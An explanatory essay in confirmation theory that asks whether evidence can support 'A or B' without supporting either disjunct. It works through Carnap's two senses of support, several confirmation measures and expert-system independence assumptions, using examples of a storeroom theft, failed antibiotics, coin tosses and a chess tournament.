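# Whether Evidence Can Support a Disjunction Without Supporting Either Disjunct

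## What it means for evidence to support an either-or claim

Evidence can make it nearly certain that one of two things is true without indicating which. Suppose an office keeps its cash box in a locked storeroom, and ten employees have cards that open the door. On Monday the box is missing, and the lock's electronic record shows that only Ada's and Ben's cards opened the door over the weekend. Assume that the record is accurate, that nobody lent out a card, and that one of the ten took the box, acting alone. Then either Ada or Ben took it. Each went in once, for about the same time, and nothing else distinguishes them.

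Whether the record supports the claim that Ada took the box depends on what "support" means. In one sense it does, because on Friday she was one of ten possible thieves and now she is one of two. In another sense it does not, because she is as likely to be innocent as guilty, and nobody could accuse her on this evidence. People who give different answers may still agree about the lock and the arithmetic. Confirmation theory, the branch of philosophy that studies how evidence bears on hypotheses it does not prove, distinguishes these senses. The general question of whether evidence can support "A or B" without supporting either A or B on its own has no answer until one picks a sense.

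### Disjunctions and probabilities

A disjunction is a claim of the form "A or B", and A and B are its disjuncts. Logicians use an inclusive "or", so a disjunction is true if at least one disjunct is true, including when both are. Fallacy Files' *Affirming a Disjunct* gives the example that either Thomas Jefferson or John Adams died on 4 July 1826. Both men died that day, so the claim is true. Someone who learns that Jefferson died that day and concludes that Adams did not has wrongly assumed that "or" rules out both disjuncts being true.

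The two deaths are overlapping hypotheses, which means that both can be true. "Ada took the box alone" and "Ben took the box alone" are incompatible hypotheses, or rivals, because at most one of them can be true. Whether two hypotheses are rivals depends on what they claim and what one already knows, not on the word "or". Without the assumption that the thief acted alone, "Ada took part" and "Ben took part" overlap, because the two may have planned it together.

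The remaining vocabulary belongs to probability. The prior of a hypothesis, P(A), is its probability before one takes the evidence into account. The posterior, P(A | E), is its probability given the evidence E. The likelihood, P(E | A), runs in the other direction: it is how probable the evidence would be if the hypothesis were true. Hájek and Joyce, in *Confirmation*, describe the posterior as reflecting the total evidence for a hypothesis once E comes in, and the likelihood as reflecting how predictable E is on the supposition that the hypothesis holds. People often mistake one for the other. Bayes' theorem connects them:

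P(A | E) / P(A) = P(E | A) / P(E)

The left side is the factor by which E multiplies the probability of A, and the right side is the factor by which supposing A multiplies the probability of E. They are equal, so E makes A more probable exactly when A makes E more probable.

In the storeroom case, we can give each of the ten employees a prior of 0.1. The record could not look as it does if anyone other than Ada or Ben had taken the box, so the likelihood for each of the other eight is zero. Ada and Ben have the same likelihood, p. P(E) is therefore 0.1p + 0.1p = 0.2p, and the factor p/(0.2p) is 5, which raises the probability for each of them from 0.1 to 0.5. Here, "nothing tells them apart" means that Ada and Ben have equal priors and equal likelihoods.

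The probability of a disjunction follows from the addition rule:

P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B)

The subtraction avoids double-counting the cases in which both are true. Rivals cannot both be true, so their probabilities add. The probability of "Ada or Ben" rises from a prior of 0.2 to a posterior of 1.

### Two senses of support

The distinction between the senses of support comes from Rudolf Carnap, whose *Logical Foundations of Probability* (1950) is one of the founding works of the field. In the preface to its second edition, in 1962, he named the two notions "firmness" and "increase of firmness". Salmon, in *Confirmation and Relevance*, restated them as a pair of definitions, D1 and D2. Write H for the hypothesis, E for the new evidence and K for what one knew already:

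- **High-probability support** (firmness, D1): P(H | E and K) > t, where t is a fixed threshold.
- **Incremental support** (increase of firmness, D2): P(H | E and K) > P(H | K).

Evidence gives H high-probability support if H is highly probable given that evidence, and incremental support if the evidence raises H's probability. Salmon calls D1 "absolute" because the definition does not refer to how probable H was on any other body of evidence. K stays the same within each example below, so the formulas can omit it.

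Salmon suggests setting t close to 1, while the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Confirmation* (2013) sets it at one half, so that a hypothesis has support if it is more likely true than false. Either threshold allows evidence to support a disjunction without supporting either disjunct. Ada and Ben, at 0.5 each, exceed neither a threshold of 0.9 nor one of 0.5, while "Ada or Ben" exceeds both. The same can happen even when the threshold is very low. If t is 0.3 and four employees are equally suspect, each has a probability of 0.25, and the disjunction for any two of them has a probability of 0.5.

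People do not always distinguish these senses in ordinary talk. Salmon's example is the remark that experiments have confirmed the special theory of relativity. This may mean that the theory is now close to certain, or that a particular result, such as a measurement of the lifetimes of mesons (short-lived subatomic particles), made the theory better supported than before.

Karl Popper's example of a single throw of a die, which Salmon retells, shows that a hypothesis can have either kind of support without the other. The die is fair, and the evidence is that an even number turns up.

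| Hypothesis | Prior | Posterior |
|---|---|---|
| "Six" | 1/6 | 1/3 |
| "Not six" | 5/6 | 2/3 |

With a threshold of one half, evidence that raises the probability of "six" from 1/6 to 1/3 gives it incremental support but not high-probability support. The same evidence gives "not six" high-probability support, even though it lowers the probability of "not six" from 5/6 to 2/3.

Popper thought the die exposed a contradiction in Carnap's theory, because the evidence supports "six" and undermines "not six", yet "not six" comes out better confirmed. Salmon replies that the contradiction appears only if "confirmed" changes its meaning mid-sentence. The evidence can raise the probability of "six" and lower that of "not six" while "not six" remains more probable. Popper did have a point about Carnap's wording, though. Carnap admitted in 1962 that his first edition had mixed two notions, taking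 its yes-or-no concept of confirmation from increase of firmness and its comparative and numerical concepts from firmness. He had himself noticed that Carl Hempel's earlier work on confirmation confused the same two notions.

The pattern is common outside games of chance. A positive test for a very rare disease makes the disease more probable but may still leave it improbable, since most positive results for a rare condition can be false alarms. Hájek and Joyce use a test for AIDS as their example. In such a case, a doctor who tells a patient that the result "supports the diagnosis" is right in the incremental sense but wrong in the other, and the patient may well take the doctor to mean that the disease is probable.

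Some writers would keep only one of the senses. The statistician I. J. Good held that we should not say evidence confirmed a hypothesis if it made the hypothesis less probable, even if the hypothesis remains close to certain. Salmon thinks that "confirm" usually carries the incremental sense. Hájek and Joyce find elements of both senses in the ordinary notion and doubt that either alone explains how people speak, which seems more accurate. In the storeroom case, a manager who wonders whether the lock's record was worth checking has incremental support in mind, while one who is deciding whether to dismiss Ada needs the high-probability kind. Both kinds of support are reasonable to want, but it is a mistake to establish one and then claim the other.

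### Where "probably" goes

Another confusion arises from the position of a single word. Compare "Probably, Ada or Ben took the box" with "Probably Ada took the box, or probably Ben did". In symbols, the first is

P(A or B | E) > t

and the second is

P(A | E) > t, or P(B | E) > t.

If either disjunct is probable, the disjunction is probable too, because a disjunction is always at least as probable as its more probable disjunct. The converse does not hold, as a medical example from Salmon shows. On a superficial diagnosis, it is 98 percent certain that a patient, Jones, has pneumonia, which in the example comes in only two kinds, bacterial and viral. The probability that he has the bacterial kind is 0.50, the probability that he has the viral kind is 0.50, and the probability that he has both is 0.02, so by the addition rule the probability that he has at least one is 0.50 + 0.50 − 0.02 =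 0.98. A doctor can say that Jones probably has bacterial or viral pneumonia, but she can't say of either kind that he probably has it, so "he probably has bacterial pneumonia or he probably has viral pneumonia" is false.

Obligation behaves in the same way. In an example from *Semantics of or and the modal/or interaction*, Jane must sing or dance, whichever she prefers. She can meet the obligation by doing either one, so neither is obligatory. The "must" applies to the disjunction but not to either disjunct, and the same is true of the "probably" in Jones's case, for a similar reason.

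People may be tempted to pass support down from a disjunction to its disjuncts partly because of how "or" works in English. Santorio and Romoli, in *Probability and implicatures*, observe that "it is likely that A or B" leads people to infer that each of A and B is possible. For Jones that inference is correct, since both kinds of pneumonia are live options. But "possible" is far weaker than "likely", and a listener who hears two names after "probably" can easily conclude that there is strong evidence for each. Mandelkern (2024), in *Disjunction and possibility*, proposes that "p or q" means that at least one of the two is true and that each is possible. The "or" in the probability formulas doesn't require each to be possible. If A is nearly certain and B is impossible, P(A or B) is still high, however odd the English sentence would sound.

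English can also mislead in the opposite direction. Yu (2014), in *Epistemic modals under disjunction*, considers someone who knows that a coin is biased but not which way, and wonders how it landed. This person can properly say "It's likely heads or it's likely tails" but can't properly assert either half. That looks like a case where "probably A, or probably B" is true although neither A nor B is probable, which the formulas rule out.

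Suppose the coin lands on its favoured side nine times in ten, and either side is equally likely to be the favoured one. The speaker's probability for heads is then 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5, and the same goes for tails, so neither outcome is probable in the sense of the formulas. The sentence sounds right because "likely" in it refers to the coin's bias, whichever side that favours, rather than to the speaker's probability given everything she knows. Yu's remedy is similar. He proposes that words such as "likely" are sensitive to a division of the possibilities that the context makes salient, here presumably into the case where the coin favours heads and the case where it favours tails.

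His other example works the same way. If a fair die has landed out of sight, one can say "It's at least four or it's probably odd". The probability of an odd number is only one half overall, but if the number is below four, it must be one, two or three. Two of those are odd, so "probably odd" holds in that case. When a sentence containing "or" and "probably" seems to go beyond the evidence, writing down P(A | E), with all of the evidence in E, usually shows what went wrong.

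### The short answer

In the high-probability sense, evidence can support "A or B" without supporting either disjunct, whether or not both disjuncts can be true together. They can't both be true in the case of Ada and Ben, but they can in the case of Jones's two kinds of pneumonia. In both cases, the disjunction is certain or nearly certain, while each disjunct has a probability of one half.

In the incremental sense, the answer depends on whether A and B can both be true. If they cannot, the probability of "A or B" is the sum of their probabilities, so evidence cannot raise it without raising the probability of at least one of them. The lock's record raised the probability of "Ada or Ben" from 0.2 to 1 by raising both Ada's and Ben's, but an increase in one would have been enough. If a camera had also shown Ben leaving with empty hands and no way to hide the box, his probability would have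 dropped to 0 and Ada's would have risen to 1, so the disjunction's whole increase would have come from hers.

When disjuncts overlap, evidence can raise the probability of each while lowering the probability of their disjunction. Salmon, following Carnap, notes this result and adds that the reverse is also possible. Evidence can therefore lower the probability of both disjuncts and still raise that of the disjunction, by making it much less probable that both are true together. A "yes" in the table means that this can happen with suitable probabilities, not that it always will.

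**Can evidence support "A or B" while supporting neither A nor B?**

| Sense of support | Incompatible disjuncts | Overlapping disjuncts |
|---|---|---|
| High-probability (posterior above a threshold) | Yes | Yes |
| Incremental (posterior above the prior) | No: at least one disjunct must gain | Yes |

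## Incompatible hypotheses: how rivals share probability

The probability that one of several incompatible hypotheses is true is the sum of their probabilities, as it was for Ada and Ben. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a medical example in which a patient has an infection of unknown origin and antibiotics fail. The failure makes a bacterial cause less likely, so it gives some support to each of several viral diagnoses, even if they are incompatible with one another.

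The numbers in this example are illustrative, since the encyclopedia gives none. Suppose exactly one of three organisms caused the patient's infection: a first virus (A), a second virus (B) or a bacterium (C). The bacterium is the usual cause, so C has a prior of 0.8, while A and B have 0.1 each. The evidence E is that the patient is still ill after a course of antibiotics. Neither virus responds to antibiotics or clears up in that time, so E is certain given A and certain given B. The antibiotics cure the bacterial infection 99 times in 100, so the probability of E given C is 0.01.

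| Hypothesis | Prior | Likelihood | Prior × likelihood | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (first virus) | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.481 |
| B (second virus) | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.481 |
| C (bacterium) | 0.8 | 0.01 | 0.008 | 0.038 |

The fourth column adds up to 0.208, which is P(E), and dividing each of its entries by 0.208 gives the posterior probabilities. The posterior probability of "A or B" is 0.962. The probability of each virus is still below one half, but it is almost five times what it was before.

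### Adding probabilities, adding gains

The probabilities of rivals still add after the evidence comes in, because conditioning on E cannot give "A and B" a positive probability if it had a probability of zero before. A third rival is incompatible with "A or B" too, so its probability adds in the same way, and so on for any number of them:

P(H₁ or H₂ or … or Hₙ | E) = P(H₁ | E) + P(H₂ | E) + … + P(Hₙ | E)

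The probabilities of incompatible hypotheses cannot add up to more than 1. If n rivals are equally probable, none can therefore exceed 1/n, however close their disjunction comes to certainty. In a fair lottery with a thousand tickets, for example, each ticket has only a 1/1000 chance of winning, even if one of them is certain to win. If the disjunction has probability s, at least one disjunct must have a probability of s/n or more, since otherwise the sum would fall short of s. With "A or B" at 0.962, the more probable virus must have a probability of at least 0.481, and in this case both have exactly that probability.

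It also follows that two rivals cannot both have high-probability support if the threshold is one half or more. In 1945 Hempel proposed a similar requirement for confirmation in general, that any observation must be logically compatible with all the hypotheses it confirms, taken together. Evidence could then never support two rivals at once. Salmon, again following Carnap, accepts this requirement for high-probability support but rejects it for incremental support. For instance, a set of measurements may fit several different curves and make each more probable than it was, although at most one can be the true curve.

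Rival hypotheses can all gain probability together only if their priors add up to less than 1, because the gain must come from the remaining possibilities. Here it comes from C, whose probability drops by 0.762. If A and B had been the only possibilities, one could have gained probability only if the other lost it, and "A or B" would have been certain from the start.

Subtracting the priors from the posteriors shows that gains add as well. Writing Δ for the posterior minus the prior,

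Δ(A or B) = Δ(A) + Δ(B)

When the disjunction of two incompatible hypotheses gains probability, its gain is the sum of the disjuncts' gains, so at least one disjunct receives at least half of it. With n rivals, at least one receives at least 1/n. In the example, the total gain of 0.762 divides equally, with 0.381 going to each virus. A doctor who says that the failed treatment supports "one virus or the other, but neither in particular" is therefore right only if "supports" means "makes highly probable".

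The sum rule doesn't guarantee that every disjunct gains probability when the disjunction does. Suppose the second virus usually clears up within the time the treatment takes, so only one patient in ten would still be ill. The likelihoods are now 1, 0.1 and 0.01, and the posteriors are 0.847, 0.085 and 0.068. "A or B" rises from 0.2 to 0.932 even though B falls from 0.1 to 0.085. The evidence is ten times as likely under B as under C, but B still loses probability because the evidence is far more likely under A. A gains 0.747, more than the disjunction's gain of 0.732.

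### Evidence that does not discriminate

In the original version, the antibiotics tell us a good deal about C and nothing about which virus is responsible. Applying Bayes' theorem to A and to B and dividing one result by the other makes this precise:

P(A | E) / P(B | E) = [P(A) / P(B)] × [P(E | A) / P(E | B)]

P(E) cancels out. If A and B have the same likelihood, the last factor is 1, so the ratio of their probabilities doesn't change. The two viruses were equally probable before the evidence, so they remain equally probable after it.

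A and B need not have equal priors. If the first virus is three times as common as the second, with priors of 0.15 for A and 0.05 for B, the same failed treatment raises A to 0.721 and B to 0.240. A now has high-probability support with a threshold of one half, and the doctor may reasonably say that the patient probably has the first virus. But her preference for A over B comes entirely from what she knew before the treatment began, because the treatment's failure only moved most of C's probability to A and B in the same three-to-one ratio as their priors.

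More evidence of this kind soon does little to raise the probability of either virus. Suppose the priors are equal again and the doctor tries a second antibiotic, of a different type, with the same likelihoods. Suppose also that, given any one of the three organisms, the first drug's failure doesn't change the chance that the second fails. If the second drug fails too, the probability of "A or B" rises from 0.962 to 0.9996, but that of A rises only from 0.481 to 0.4998. No number of failed antibiotics could raise it above one half. Salmon mentions the general possibility that positive results could keep raising a hypothesis's probability while it approached, say, 1/4 instead of 1. To separate A from B, the doctor needs a test that is more likely to give a particular result with one virus than with the other.

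### The likelihood of a disjunction

A disjunction has a likelihood of its own. By the definition of conditional probability, P(E | A or B) is the probability that E is true together with A or with B, divided by the probability of "A or B". For rivals, both parts of the fraction are sums:

P(E | A or B) = [P(A) × P(E | A) + P(B) × P(E | B)] / [P(A) + P(B)]

The likelihood of a disjunction of incompatible hypotheses is the average of their likelihoods, weighted by their priors. For the two viruses it is 1, since both likelihoods are 1. For "B or C", which amounts to "not A" here, it is (0.1 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.01) / 0.9 = 0.12. This is much closer to C's 0.01 than to B's 1 because C's prior is eight times B's.

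Because of these weights, a disjunction has no definite likelihood until we say how probable its parts are. People who agree about what each organism would do to the patient may therefore still disagree about how well "B or C" predicts the evidence. A colleague who gives B a prior of 0.4 and C a prior of 0.5 will get a likelihood of 0.45 for "B or C" instead of 0.12, even though neither doctor has made a mistake about the drug.

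At least one disjunct must become more probable by as large a factor as the disjunction does, which is a stronger guarantee than the share of 1/n. By Bayes' theorem, the evidence multiplies the probability of any hypothesis by its likelihood divided by P(E). The factor for a disjunction of rivals is therefore an average of the factors for its disjuncts, and an average cannot exceed the largest number in it. If a thousand viruses had shared the prior of 0.2 equally, each would have risen only from 0.0002 to about 0.00096, but each would still have become 4.8 times as probable, just as their disjunction did. Adding disjuncts can therefore make the individual gains arbitrarily small, but at least one disjunct still receives incremental support whenever the disjunction does.

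The evidence raises the probability of A from 0.1 to 0.481 but lowers that of "A or C" from 0.9 to 0.519, because C loses twice as much probability as A gains. Evidence can therefore raise the probability of one disjunct while lowering that of the disjunction, even though the disjunct entails the disjunction. Evidence can also make a disjunction highly probable without making either disjunct highly probable.

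### Does the disjunction get more support than its disjuncts?

So far, incremental support has been a matter of yes or no. It is natural to ask how much support the evidence gives, and whether "A or B" gets more of it than A does. That depends on the measure. Eells and Fitelson (2000), in *Measuring Confirmation and Evidence*, define the three common ones, two of them with a logarithm that affects the scale but not the ranking. Without the logarithms, they are:

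- the ratio, P(H | E) / P(H)
- the difference, P(H | E) − P(H)
- the likelihood ratio, P(E | H) / P(E | not H)

The likelihood ratio is the factor by which the evidence multiplies the odds on H, where the odds are P(H) / P(not H). The odds on A start at 1 to 9. Since "not A" has a likelihood of 0.12, the likelihood ratio for A is 1/0.12, or about 8.3. The only alternative to "A or B" is C, which has a likelihood of 0.01, so the likelihood ratio for "A or B" is 1/0.01, or 100.

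The table gives all three measures for the original example, in which the second virus always outlasts the treatment, and for the version in which it usually clears up.

| Measure | A, original | "A or B", original | A, if B usually clears up | "A or B", if B usually clears up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ratio | 4.8 | 4.8 | 8.5 | 4.7 |
| Difference | 0.38 | 0.76 | 0.75 | 0.73 |
| Likelihood ratio | 8.3 | 100 | 50 | 55 |

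In the original version, the disjunction gets the same support as A by the ratio, twice as much by the difference and twelve times as much by the likelihood ratio. In the other version, the disjunction gets less support than A by the ratio and the difference, but slightly more by the likelihood ratio.

These disagreements reflect different principles about what a measure of support should do. The ratio satisfies the law of likelihood, on which evidence supports one hypothesis more than another exactly when the first has the higher likelihood. In the original version, "A or B" and A both have a likelihood of 1, so by this law the evidence supports them equally. Crupi, Chater and Tentori (2013), in *New Axioms for Probability and Likelihood Ratio Measures*, prove that any measure satisfying the law and two further conditions ranks every case as the ratio does. The conditions are that support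 depends only on the probabilities of H, of E and of both together, and that of two pieces of evidence, the one that leaves H more probable supports it more.

The difference measure follows from the principle that adding a rival B to A should increase the support exactly when the evidence makes B more probable, and decrease it exactly when the evidence makes B less probable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives this as the measure's defining axiom, although its formula has the inequality reversed, as one can check against the table. In the original version, B becomes more probable, and adding it raises the difference from 0.38 to 0.76. In the other version, B becomes slightly less probable, and adding it lowers the difference from 0.75 to 0.73. The likelihood ratio violates this principle, since adding B in that second version raises it from 50 to 55. Adding B lowers the disjunction's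 own likelihood, but it also removes a fairly good predictor of the evidence from the alternatives, which has a larger effect on the ratio.

A principle about combining evidence singles out the likelihood ratio. If two observations are independent of each other both when H is true and when H is false, the support one gives H should not depend on whether the other is already known. The measure is convenient because the ratios from such observations can be multiplied. According to I. J. Good, cited by Crupi and colleagues, Alan Turing relied on it to break codes during the Second World War. Doctors use it to express the value of a diagnostic test.

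Philosophers disagree about which measure is best. Roche's *Confirmation, increase in probability, and the likelihood ratio measure* describes an argument by José Zalabardo that the likelihood ratio is adequate while the ratio and the difference are not. Franz Huber has defended the difference. The ratio has the fewest defenders, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports some consensus that the objections to it are compelling. The entry also covers a fourth measure, which divides a hypothesis's gain in probability by the gain that would have made it certain. In the original version, this gives 0.42 for A and 0.95 for "A or B", so the disjunction scores higher on this measure too.

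Hájek and Joyce suggest that different measures may capture different and complementary notions of support, which seems right for disjunctions. A doctor deciding whether to stop the antibiotics cares that the probability of "A or B" has risen by 0.76. For a doctor who wants to know whether the disjunction predicted the failure better than A did, the relevant measure is the ratio, which correctly shows no advantage. All of these measures agree on whether there is any support, because each is above its neutral value (1 for the two ratios, 0 for the others) exactly when the posterior exceeds the prior. Choosing a different measure therefore cannot make it true that evidence supports a disjunction of rivals without supporting any of them.

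### Splitting a hypothesis is not evidence against it

The probability of a hypothesis also depends on how specific it is. Suppose that the first virus comes in ten equally common subtypes, all of which outlast the treatment. Each subtype has a prior of 0.01 and a posterior of 0.048. Together they still have a posterior of 0.481, the same as the second virus, because listing the subtypes separately adds no information about the patient. Someone who compares each subtype with the second virus may wrongly conclude that the second virus is now the favourite.

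Whether evidence incrementally supports a subtype depends on how the subtype's posterior compares with its own prior. Here the posterior is 0.048, which is 4.8 times the prior of 0.01, so the evidence supports the subtype. It is a mistake to compare the subtype's posterior with the posterior for the whole virus instead, because a specific claim can never be more probable than a general claim it implies, whatever the evidence.

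A similar mistake can happen before the evidence comes in. If the doctor splits the first virus into two types and gives every virus on the list an equal prior, each of the three entries gets a third of the 0.2 that the viruses share. The first virus now has a prior of 0.133, and the failed treatment raises it to 0.641, above one half. The second virus ends at 0.321. The patient's condition and the drug are the same as before, and the doctor has only listed one diagnosis as two. The same mistake can occur in arguments that count the possible mechanisms inside a neural network.

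Splitting can also give a misleading impression of what the evidence is about. Let X be the claim that the patient was born on an even-numbered day, with a probability of one half whatever the infection. "A and X" has a prior of 0.05 and a posterior of 0.240, so the failed treatment gives incremental support to the claim that the patient has the first virus and was born on an even-numbered day. Hawthorne and Fitelson (2004) discuss this as the problem of irrelevant conjunction in *Re-solving Irrelevant Conjunction with Probabilistic Independence*. The failed treatment is not evidence about the patient's birthday, since the probability of X alone stays at one half. All of the support for "A and X" comes from A. The measures again react differently. Adding X lowers the difference from 0.38 to 0.19 and the likelihood ratio from 8.3 to 6.0, but the ratio of posterior to prior stays at 4.8.

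Some splits are informative. Suppose the antibiotics fail against the bacterium once in a hundred times because one infection in a hundred is with a resistant strain, which the drug never cures, while it always cures the ordinary strain. C then divides into a resistant version, with a prior of 0.008 and a likelihood of 1, and an ordinary version, with a prior of 0.792 and a likelihood of zero. The weighted average likelihood is still 0.01, so C as a whole falls from 0.8 to 0.038 as before. But the resistant version rises from 0.008 to 0.038, by the same factor of 4.8 as the two viruses, and now accounts for all of C's remaining probability.

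### Why evidence for a disjunction accumulates differently

The resistant strain matters once there is more than one piece of evidence. Two observations, E₁ and E₂, are independent given a hypothesis H if learning E₁ does not change the probability of E₂ once H is assumed. Even when E₁ and E₂ are independent given each disjunct, they are usually not independent given the disjunction.

The failures of the two antibiotics of different types are independent given each of A, B and C. Each failure on its own multiplies the odds on A by 8.3. Multiplying twice would raise the odds from 1/9 to 7.7, a probability of 0.885. The same calculation gives 0.885 for B. But A and B are rivals, so their probabilities cannot add up to 1.77.

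Multiplying likelihood ratios is valid only if the observations are independent given A and also given "not A", which here means "B or C". Before the first failure, most of the probability of "B or C" belongs to C, and the probability of a failure given "B or C" is only 0.12. The first failure nearly eliminates C, leaving mostly B, and if B is true, the second drug should fail too. The probability of the second failure, given "B or C" and the first failure, is therefore 0.927. As a result, the second failure multiplies the odds on A by 1.08 rather than 8.3, raising the probability of A from 0.481 to 0.4998, as in the earlier calculation.

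Heckerman and Horvitz (2013), in *The Myth of Modularity in Rule-Based Systems*, show how large the effect can be with an example of three urns. The first contains equal numbers of black and white balls, the second only white balls and the third only black ones. Someone draws balls with replacement from an urn chosen at random. If the first ball is black, the probability of the first urn stays at 1/3, because "first urn" and "second or third urn" both give black a probability of one half. If the first ball is white and the next is black, the urn must be the first. A black ball therefore leaves the probability of "second or third urn" unchanged when it is drawn first, but refutes that disjunction when it follows a white ball. Heckerman and Horvitz describe such a disjunction as a "mixture" of hypotheses. The first draw changes the proportions of the mixture, and therefore the probability it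 gives to black on the second draw.

Designers of early expert systems, programs that imitated specialists by applying rules to evidence, ran into this difficulty. One such program, PROSPECTOR, which was used for mineral prospecting, assumed that pieces of evidence were independent both given a hypothesis and given its negation. Edwin Pednault, Steven Zucker and L. V. Muresan claimed in 1981 that if there are three or more rival hypotheses and exactly one is true, these assumptions prevent any evidence from changing the probability of any hypothesis. Glymour (1985), in *Independence Assumptions and Bayesian Updating*, found a counterexample in which one piece of evidence eliminates every hypothesis but one.

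Johnson (1985), in *Independence and Bayesian Updating Methods*, then proved a weaker version of the claim, that under these assumptions at most one piece of evidence can change the probability of any given hypothesis. The programs could therefore learn about a hypothesis from one piece of evidence, but they could not accumulate evidence about it from several sources, which is what they were built to do.

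Johnson recommends keeping the assumption of independence given each specific hypothesis, where it is often at least roughly true, and dropping it given the hypothesis's negation. His example is two instruments that measure the same quantity, each with its own random error. If the true value is exactly 20, the two readings are independent, because only the errors vary. If we know only that the true value is not 20, a first reading of 35 makes a second reading near 35 much more probable. This is because "not 20" is a disjunction of all the other values, and the first reading makes those near 35 more probable.

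This also counts against the likelihood ratio, at least in cases with three or more rivals. The measure's special advantage is that one can multiply the ratios from separate observations, but Johnson's theorem shows that the conditions for doing so almost never hold in such cases. The individual ratios are still correct, but one has to calculate each of them given the earlier evidence.

A hypothesis that looks like a single claim may also be a disjunction, as the bacterial hypothesis C is when the bacterium has two strains. Suppose the doctor repeats the first antibiotic instead of trying a different drug, and the patient remains ill. If she treats the two failures as independent given C, their joint likelihood will be 0.01 × 0.01, and C will drop to 0.0004. But only the resistant strain could have survived the first course, and it is certain to survive the second. The correct joint likelihood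 for C is therefore 0.01, the same as for one failure, and C stays at 0.038. The second course provides no evidence about whether the infection is viral. The doctor would have avoided the error if she had listed the two strains separately, updated each, and added the results only at the end.

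## Overlapping hypotheses: how a disjunction can gain when neither disjunct does

When A and B can both be true, the addition rule subtracts the probability that both are, and evidence can change that probability as well. Applying the rule to the posteriors and then to the priors, and subtracting one result from the other, gives an identity for the changes. With Δ again standing for the posterior minus the prior,

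Δ(A or B) = Δ(A) + Δ(B) − Δ(A and B)

For rivals the last term is zero, so their disjunction cannot gain probability unless at least one of them does. For overlapping hypotheses the last term can be negative, and subtracting it then adds to the disjunction's change in probability. If neither A nor B gains, "A or B" gains exactly when "A and B" loses more than A and B lose together. For example, if A and B each lose 0.1, "A and B" has to lose more than 0.2 for "A or B" to gain.

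Salmon pictures the two hypotheses as overlapping rectangles whose areas stand for their probabilities. He uses the picture for the opposite case, in which both rectangles grow but together cover less area because they overlap much more. Two rectangles can also stay the same size, or even shrink a little, and together cover more area because they no longer overlap.

### Two coins

Someone tosses two fair coins out of sight and truthfully reports that they landed differently. Let A be "the first coin landed heads" and B "the second coin landed heads". The four possible outcomes, HH, HT, TH and TT, are equally probable before the report, which eliminates HH and TT.

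| Claim | Outcomes that make it true | Prior | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | HH, HT | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| B | HH, TH | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| A and B | HH | 1/4 | 0 |
| A or B | HH, HT, TH | 3/4 | 1 |

Someone who bet on heads for either coin alone learns nothing about whether they won, but someone who bet that at least one coin landed heads learns that they did. The probability of the disjunction rises by 1/4, and the probability of the conjunction falls by the same amount.

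The report has a probability of 1/2 given A and 1/2 given B, but 2/3 given "A or B". This could not happen if A and B were mutually exclusive, because the likelihood of their disjunction would then be an average of their own likelihoods. But A and B share the outcome HH, which the report excludes. HH makes up half the probability of each disjunct but only a third of the probability of "A or B", where it is counted once.

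If neither disjunct gains, the posterior of the disjunction cannot exceed the sum of the disjuncts' priors, because its probability is never more than the sum of theirs. For example, if A and B each have a prior of 0.1, the probability of "A or B" cannot rise above 0.2 unless at least one of them gains. The sum of the priors is at most twice the prior of the disjunction, so evidence that more than doubles the probability of "A or B" must raise the probability of at least one disjunct.

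The gain also cannot exceed one half. It can be no larger than the prior of "A and B", which is the most probability the conjunction can lose, and no larger than the distance between the disjunction's prior and 1. Coins that usually match can come close to this limit. Suppose a hidden device makes two coins land the same way 98 times in 100, with heads and tails equally likely. The prior of "at least one landed heads" is 0.51, and the report that the coins landed differently raises it to 1, while each coin's probability of heads stays at one half.

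### The chess tournament

In the coin example, the evidence leaves the probability of each disjunct unchanged. Evidence can also lower the probability of both disjuncts and still raise the probability of the disjunction. Salmon borrows an example from Carnap in which ten people play in a chess tournament, each with the same chance of winning. The players are grouped as follows, with M for a man and W for a woman.

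| | Local players | Out-of-towners |
|---|---|---|
| Juniors | M, W, W | M, M |
| Seniors | M, M | W, W, W |

Let A be "an out-of-towner wins" and B "a senior wins". Salmon's evidence is that a woman wins, which makes each disjunct more probable but the disjunction less probable. If the evidence is instead that a man wins, each disjunct becomes less probable and the disjunction more probable. *The Confirmation of Scientific Hypotheses* retells Salmon's example to refute another of Hempel's requirements, that evidence for a hypothesis must also support everything the hypothesis entails.

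| Claim about the winner | Prior | Given that a woman wins | Given that a man wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: out-of-towner | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| B: senior | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| A and B | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0 |
| A or B | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.8 |

If the threshold for high probability is one half, the news that a man won supports "an out-of-towner or a senior won" in both the incremental and the high-probability sense. It supports neither "an out-of-towner won" nor "a senior won" in either sense.

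The three senior out-of-towners are all women. Eliminating them considerably lowers the probability of each disjunct, because they are three of the five out-of-towners and three of the five seniors. It lowers the probability of the disjunction less, because they are only three of the seven players who would make it true. The news also eliminates the two local junior women, who are two of the three players who would make the disjunction false. That leaves five men, four of whom are out-of-towners or seniors.

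In both examples the evidence refutes "A and B", as a failed prediction can refute two assumptions taken together. But "A or B" can also gain if the evidence only makes "A and B" sufficiently less probable.

### Why the reversal always works

Replacing "a woman wins" with "a man wins" reverses every change because the prior of any hypothesis H is a weighted average of its posteriors given E and given "not E":

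P(H) = P(E) × P(H | E) + P(not E) × P(H | not E)

E raises the probability of a claim exactly when "not E" would lower it. So any case in which E raises the probability of each of A and B but lowers that of "A or B" is also a case in which "not E" lowers the probability of each but raises that of "A or B".

The changes are equally large in the tournament because a man and a woman are equally likely to win. In general, the less probable result has the larger effect. Salmon returns to his patient Jones and imagines a test that reliably detects patients with both kinds of pneumonia. A positive result raises the probability that Jones has each kind from 0.50 to 0.90, and the probability that he has both from 0.02 to 0.89. But it lowers the probability that he has pneumonia at all from 0.98 to 0.91, because people who test positive without having both kinds usually have neither.

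Salmon doesn't say how often the test is positive. If it is positive for 2 percent of patients like Jones, a negative result lowers the probability of each kind of pneumonia from 0.50 to about 0.492 and raises the probability that Jones has pneumonia from 0.98 to about 0.981. No doctor would notice changes this small. Salmon grants that he has no real scientific example of evidence that supports two hypotheses but undermines their disjunction. Evidence that undermines both hypotheses but supports their disjunction may well be more common than it seems, since an unremarkable negative result can have this effect, if only slightly.

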